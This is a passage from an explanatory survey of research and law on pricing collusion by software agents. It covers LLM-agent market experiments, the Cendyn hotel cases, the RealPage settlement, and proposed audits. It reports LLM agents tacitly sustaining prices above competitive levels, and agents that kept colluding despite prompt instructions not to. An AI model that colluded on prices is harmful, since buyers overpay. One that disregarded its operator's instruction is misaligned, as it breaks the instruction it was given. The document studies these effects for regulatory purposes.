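Real competitors differ in their goals and in what they know. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether high prices survive such differences. They used an open-weight DeepSeek model in the same two-seller market, with 10 sessions of up to 1,000 periods for each setup. The prompts set a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and zero for short-sighted ones. In another setup, only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices. They then repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, using five sessions per setup.

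| Sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |

The DeepSeek agents behaved much as theory predicts. Two patient agents priced 22 percent above the competitive level, two short-sighted agents priced at it, and either kind of difference between the agents cut that increase by more than half. Fish and colleagues had found no such effect when they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit. But they still asked GPT-4 for profit over many periods, whereas a discount factor of zero means ignoring future profit.

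Keppo and colleagues consider the GPT-5-mini results consistent with this, because differences between the sellers again lowered prices. But here the differences probably raised profits rather than lowering them. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. At that price, each would earn only about 0.239 per period, barely more than under competition. When one agent was short-sighted, the average price was 2.00, at which each would earn about 0.333, close to the monopoly profit.

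Adding sellers also weakens collusion less than Keppo and colleagues report. They found that four DeepSeek agents priced only 11 percent above the competitive level and five only 3 percent, but they measured both against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is 1.33 with four sellers and about 1.31 with five, so the agents priced about 23 and 15 percent above the competitive level. By this measure, four sellers did roughly as well as two. Three sellers averaged 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of three.

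### Four sellers, four models

Lee tested whether it matters if competitors use models from different companies. He used a version of the market with four sellers, run by the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, and kept their reasoning to a minimum. He gave them all the same prompt, a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first one. He ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The monopoly price in this market is 2.05.

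| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Sessions that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
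| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT agents earned less than competitive sellers would because their prices drifted so high that many buyers bought nothing. This hurt buyers even more than sellers, because those who still bought paid more than a cartel would have charged.

Mixing models didn't reduce profits in general. Markets with Gemini tended to earn high profits, apparently because of the agents' opening prices. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped adjusting, so markets that opened at high prices tended to settle at high prices. These patterns are tentative, since none of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets was statistically significant on Lee's main test after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

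When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, the agents with the lower prices profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. By charging slightly less, the DeepSeek agents achieved a profit gain of 87 percent, compared with 59 percent for the Gemini agents. The fast seller in the repricing example also benefits by pricing just below a rival that keeps its price high.

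Lee's agents rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After period 30, Gemini agents lowered their prices in the period after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. Yet a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices in many of these markets seem to have stayed high because no agent tried a large cut, which is closer to the incomplete learning seen in some Q-learning agents than to tacit collusion.

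Lee's results conflict less with those of Keppo and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues gave their sellers different goals or information, and prices fell. Lee changed only the model, and the outcome depended on which models competed. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one, with the same goals and information, prices barely changed.

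### What the agent gets to see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and changed how it received information. In the usual two-seller market, agents that read the full record of past prices charged about the monopoly price. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the record with a summary cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Making both changes and letting the agents revise their pricing only every 50 periods reduced the excess to 13 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

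The difference was even larger in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Buyers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade when the agents saw the full record, and 95 percent when the agents worked from summaries without seeing their rival's prices.

Sellers might adopt LLM agents even where this lowers prices. Over 2,000 periods, an agent working from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit against older learning programs such as Exp3. It did this by undercutting them while they were still exploring. LLM agents largely lost this advantage against programs that could work out what every possible price would have earned.

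### Telling the agents not to collude

An LLM agent takes written instructions, so a seller could tell it not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, and the average price of two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive level. At that price a seller barely covers its costs and earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep using such a prompt.

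*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, found the opposite in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. According to Lee's summary, banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it among agents that included GPT-5 Mini, while an outside enforcement system did. The type of market may explain the difference. In earlier experiments with this setup, firms colluded by each giving up the product its rival could make more cheaply. An agent could do that without recognising it as collusion, because leaving a market where a rival has lower costs is often sensible anyway.

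## Who is liable when no one agreed to fix prices?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read it as requiring some form of agreement. Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high may therefore escape it, by the following argument:

1. Price-fixing law punishes agreements.
2. An agreement requires some meeting of minds.
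3. When sellers' programs learn independently, no minds meet, because the programs only observe one another's public prices.
4. So buyers can pay collusive prices without anyone being liable.

The rule that only agreements count has a partial exception in the US, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement. In 1984 an appeals court refused to let it use this power against makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court wanted evidence of anticompetitive intent, or of the lack of a legitimate business reason. The FTC is now using the same power against Amazon, alleging that a program called Project Nessie identified products on which rival shops would follow a price increase, then raised their prices. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024.

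Courts can infer a meeting of minds from circumstantial evidence, even if the competitors never signed anything or spoke. Such an understanding, which lawyers sometimes call a tacit agreement, is illegal. Tacit collusion in the economists' sense is legal, because each seller merely acts on what it expects its rivals to do.

Whether sellers have made an agreement also depends on how they chose their pricing programs. If den Boer and colleagues are right that sellers would probably need a cartel agreement to set up matching Q-learning agents, existing law covers that agreement. But two sellers could easily pick the same popular language model without consulting each other.

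### Why courts tolerate tacit collusion

The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that sellers who avoid price cuts because their rivals would respond behave as any sensible seller would, and that a court couldn't usefully order them to stop. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, made the same point in a 1988 appeals court opinion. A judge can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react. The judge could order a lower price, but would then have to work out the right price and keep updating it.

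Richard Posner argued in 1969 that courts could treat tacit collusion as a kind of agreement. But in 2015, as an appeals judge, he wrote in a case about text-message prices that tacit collusion does not violate antitrust law.

Turner's objection is weaker when a program sets the price. A firm can remove rivals' past prices from its program's inputs, and in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, agents without memory lost most of their profit gain. An investigator can also test how a program would respond to a price cut, which isn't possible with a manager's private intentions.

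### Software that carries out an agreement

Liability is easiest to establish when people agreed to fix prices before using software to set them. In 2013 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed with other sellers to fix the prices of certain posters, then wrote code that set his prices accordingly. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. In Britain, the poster sellers Trod and GB eye agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod £163,371 in 2016.

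The software made no difference to liability in either case. Most later litigation concerns a harder situation, in which competitors buy their pricing software from the same vendor.

### Competitors that share a vendor

Lawyers picture this arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, the competing sellers as the spokes, and any agreement among the sellers as the rim. Without such an agreement, there is no price-fixing conspiracy among competitors.

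Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn. Las Vegas hotel guests lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels won the right to continue their case in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (July 29, 2026). Both courts had to assume that the guests' factual allegations were true.

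| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim on appeal** | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn helped raise prices | The hotels agreed with one another, through Cendyn, to fix prices |
| **Hotels' confidential data** | Guests did not allege that Cendyn pooled it | Guests alleged that Cendyn used it to advise competing hotels |
| **Recommendations accepted** | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
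| **Hotels began using the software** | 2004 to 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| **Result** | Dismissed | Case continues |

The Las Vegas guests first alleged an agreement among the hotels but dropped that claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit considered only the licences. It found that they left every hotel free to compete. A hotel could reject a recommended price, buy other software or undercut its neighbours. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Several hotels might hire the same firm and raise their prices after reading its reports, but each would still want to win the others' customers.

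In a footnote, the judges added that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. They also did not decide whether a seller may bind itself to charge whatever price a vendor's program sets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

The Third Circuit agreed that similar pricing isn't enough to suggest an agreement, since tacit collusion could also produce it. The guests had to allege additional facts, which courts call "plus factors". One plus factor was the pooled data. The guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on its competitors' current prices and occupancy, and knew that its competitors knew this too.

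Another plus factor was that the hotels seemed to act against their own interests. Casino-hotels earn more than half their revenue from gambling, so an empty room also means fewer gamblers. Yet in 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The judges went too far in seeing no explanation except collusion, since US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over those years and the pandemic disrupted travel. But at this stage the guests needed only a plausible claim. They also alleged that Cendyn discouraged hotels from overriding its prices, and that one of its executives had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

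Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two courts. The conflict is smaller than the results suggest, because the courts considered different claims and different alleged facts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes an emerging consensus that claims can survive if the vendor pooled confidential data and otherwise fail. Oddly, the two groups of guests alleged different facts about the same vendor's software, and the Third Circuit took no position on whether it pools the hotels' data.

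US enforcement agencies have argued for a broader rule, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). They contend that competitors can break the law without agreeing directly with one another if a vendor proposes collective action and they accept by signing up. They also argue that using a shared program to set starting prices can be illegal even if the final prices differ.

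None of this would apply to two sellers that each run their own program on public prices, because they have no common vendor to make a proposal and exchange no confidential data.

### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) set these main terms:

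- The software may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- The models may not identify differences between areas smaller than a state.
- If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move from one day to the next, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases.
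- RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting its recommendations.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

The terms last seven years, although the Justice Department can end them after four, according to Mondaq's *Last Year's Rent*. Renters also sued RealPage and dozens of landlords. In October 2026, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Several states are still pursuing their own claims.

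The settlement does not ban learning from public information, including the rents landlords advertise. A program that learned from advertisements alone to keep rents high could comply with every limit on confidential data.

### New state laws

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using one as part of an anticompetitive agreement and bans coercing others into adopting its prices (Alston & Bird, 2025). A companion law, SB 763, raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million.

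AB 325 covers pricing algorithms that use public data, so two shops that bought the same learning program might be using a common pricing algorithm even if it used only public prices. A plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, but the law makes such a case easier to start because the plaintiff no longer has to allege facts suggesting that the sellers did not act independently. The law does not cover sellers that each develop their own program. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

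New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes further. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Rosen, 2025) explains that a landlord makes an unlawful agreement by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". In essence, such software collects rents or similar information from at least two landlords, processes it and recommends rents. The landlord doesn't have to agree with anyone, because the law treats using the software as the agreement.

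This wording might even cover a landlord's own program that gathered rivals' advertised rents. A court would have to decide whether reading rents from a website counts as collecting them from landlords. If it does, New York has closed part of the gap for housing. But the law restricts the information a program uses rather than identifying collusion, so it would also ban a program that used rivals' rents to undercut them.

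Connecticut has also restricted rental-pricing software, with penalties of up to $1 million for a company, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). In Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would presume an agreement when companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. The presumption would not cover independent programs that share no information. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) reported that the bill was with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

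### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans both agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system shared by travel agencies had messaged the agencies to announce a 3 percent cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had taken part if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself.

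Liability still requires some communication, however. The court has long held that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' behaviour, provided they don't make contact to influence it. Independent learning from public prices appears to be legal under this rule. The UK's Competition Act uses nearly the same language as Article 101.

In the UK, the CMA can also investigate a whole market and order changes if some feature of it harms competition, even if firms have made no agreement and broken no law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023, which can apply to uniform behaviour by competitors. The European Commission considered one in 2020, partly because of the risk that algorithms would encourage tacit collusion, but did not adopt it. These powers can change how a market works in future, but they don't compensate buyers who have already overpaid.

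### Banning programs that punish price cuts

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposes banning pricing programs that support high prices with a reward-punishment strategy, whether or not anyone agreed to fix prices. He argues that courts look for communication because they can't observe the strategies in managers' heads. But a program's strategy is in its code, which investigators could read. They could also give the program invented market histories and record the prices it sets.

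He suggests deciding which features to ban by running many learning programs in simulated markets. Researchers would look for features common among programs that reached high prices and rare among those that priced competitively. They would then check whether a ban would also remove programs that benefit buyers.

The main difficulty is that competition can look like punishment. In the two-seller market of the 2020 experiment, a program that maximizes only current profit would charge about 1.61 against a rival charging 1.78. If the rival cut its price to 1.54, the program would lower its own to about 1.50, just as buyers would want. To prove punishment, an investigator would have to show that a program had cut its price below the level that maximizes current profit, which requires a good estimate of costs and demand.

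The result can also depend on the test. An investigator who tried only a one-period price cut against the Q-learning agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained would conclude that the agents deterred undercutting, while one who tried a longer plan would conclude that they didn't. Neither test would detect programs that keep prices high without threats.

### Auditing the prices instead of the program

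*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, proposes an audit that doesn't require access to the code. The audit uses a seller's price and sales records to estimate whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices under the same market conditions. The measure is close to the swap regret used in the research on collusion without threats. A seller passes if its prices were roughly the best response to the market it faced.

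Suppose both sellers in the 2020 market charge the monopoly price. Either could have earned about 0.41 per period instead of 0.3375 by charging 1.66 while its rival kept the monopoly price, so both would fail the test. If both charged the competitive price, neither could have earned more by changing its price, so both would pass, even though that price is well above cost. The test therefore protects sellers whose prices are high because their costs are high or because buyers prefer their products.

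The audit can also catch some collusion that doesn't rely on threats. In the earlier example, the entrant that randomly charged 0.49 or 1 would fail the audit because it could have earned about four times as much by always pricing just below its rival. The rival, a no-regret program that the entrant had steered toward a high price, would pass.

A seller could cheat by overstating its costs, so a 2025 follow-up by Hartline and two co-authors suggests that authorities set a plausible range of costs for each industry. In the 2020 market, a seller with a true cost of 1 would have to claim a cost of about 1.53 to make the monopoly price look competitive. An auditor should notice a lie that large, but a seller charging only slightly too much could tell a smaller lie that is harder to detect.

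The audit could also punish innocent sellers. A program that hasn't yet learned the market will charge the wrong prices and may fail the audit even though nobody colluded. The slow seller in the repricing example might also fail, because it would seem to be giving up about 7 percent of its profit if the auditor held the rival's price fixed. The slow seller would pass if the auditor used sales figures that already reflected the rival's response.

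In their 2022 article on dynamic pricing and consumer harm, Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein propose regulating when and how firms set prices, which would avoid the question of collusion. Similarly, in 2011 Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while allowing cuts at any time. Such rules are easy to check, but they also bind sellers that have done nothing wrong. A seller that can raise its price only once a day may also raise it further in case its costs go up.

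### Making the firm answer for its program

A simpler proposal is to hold a firm responsible for whatever its pricing program does. The European Commission already takes this view in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control, so the firm can't escape a price-fixing charge by blaming its software.

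Holding a firm responsible for its program's pricing doesn't make that pricing illegal. If a manager may lawfully match a rival's high price, a firm whose program does the same breaks no law either. To prohibit it, lawmakers would need to create a new duty. A duty never to charge more than the competitive price would be too strict, because sellers rarely know what that price is and many would exceed it by accident.

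A narrower duty would require firms to test their programs before using them and to withdraw any they find to punish rivals for cutting prices. If firms were liable only for what they knew, they would have a reason not to test. A written instruction not to collude should not be a complete defence, since language models given such an instruction have sometimes colluded anyway.
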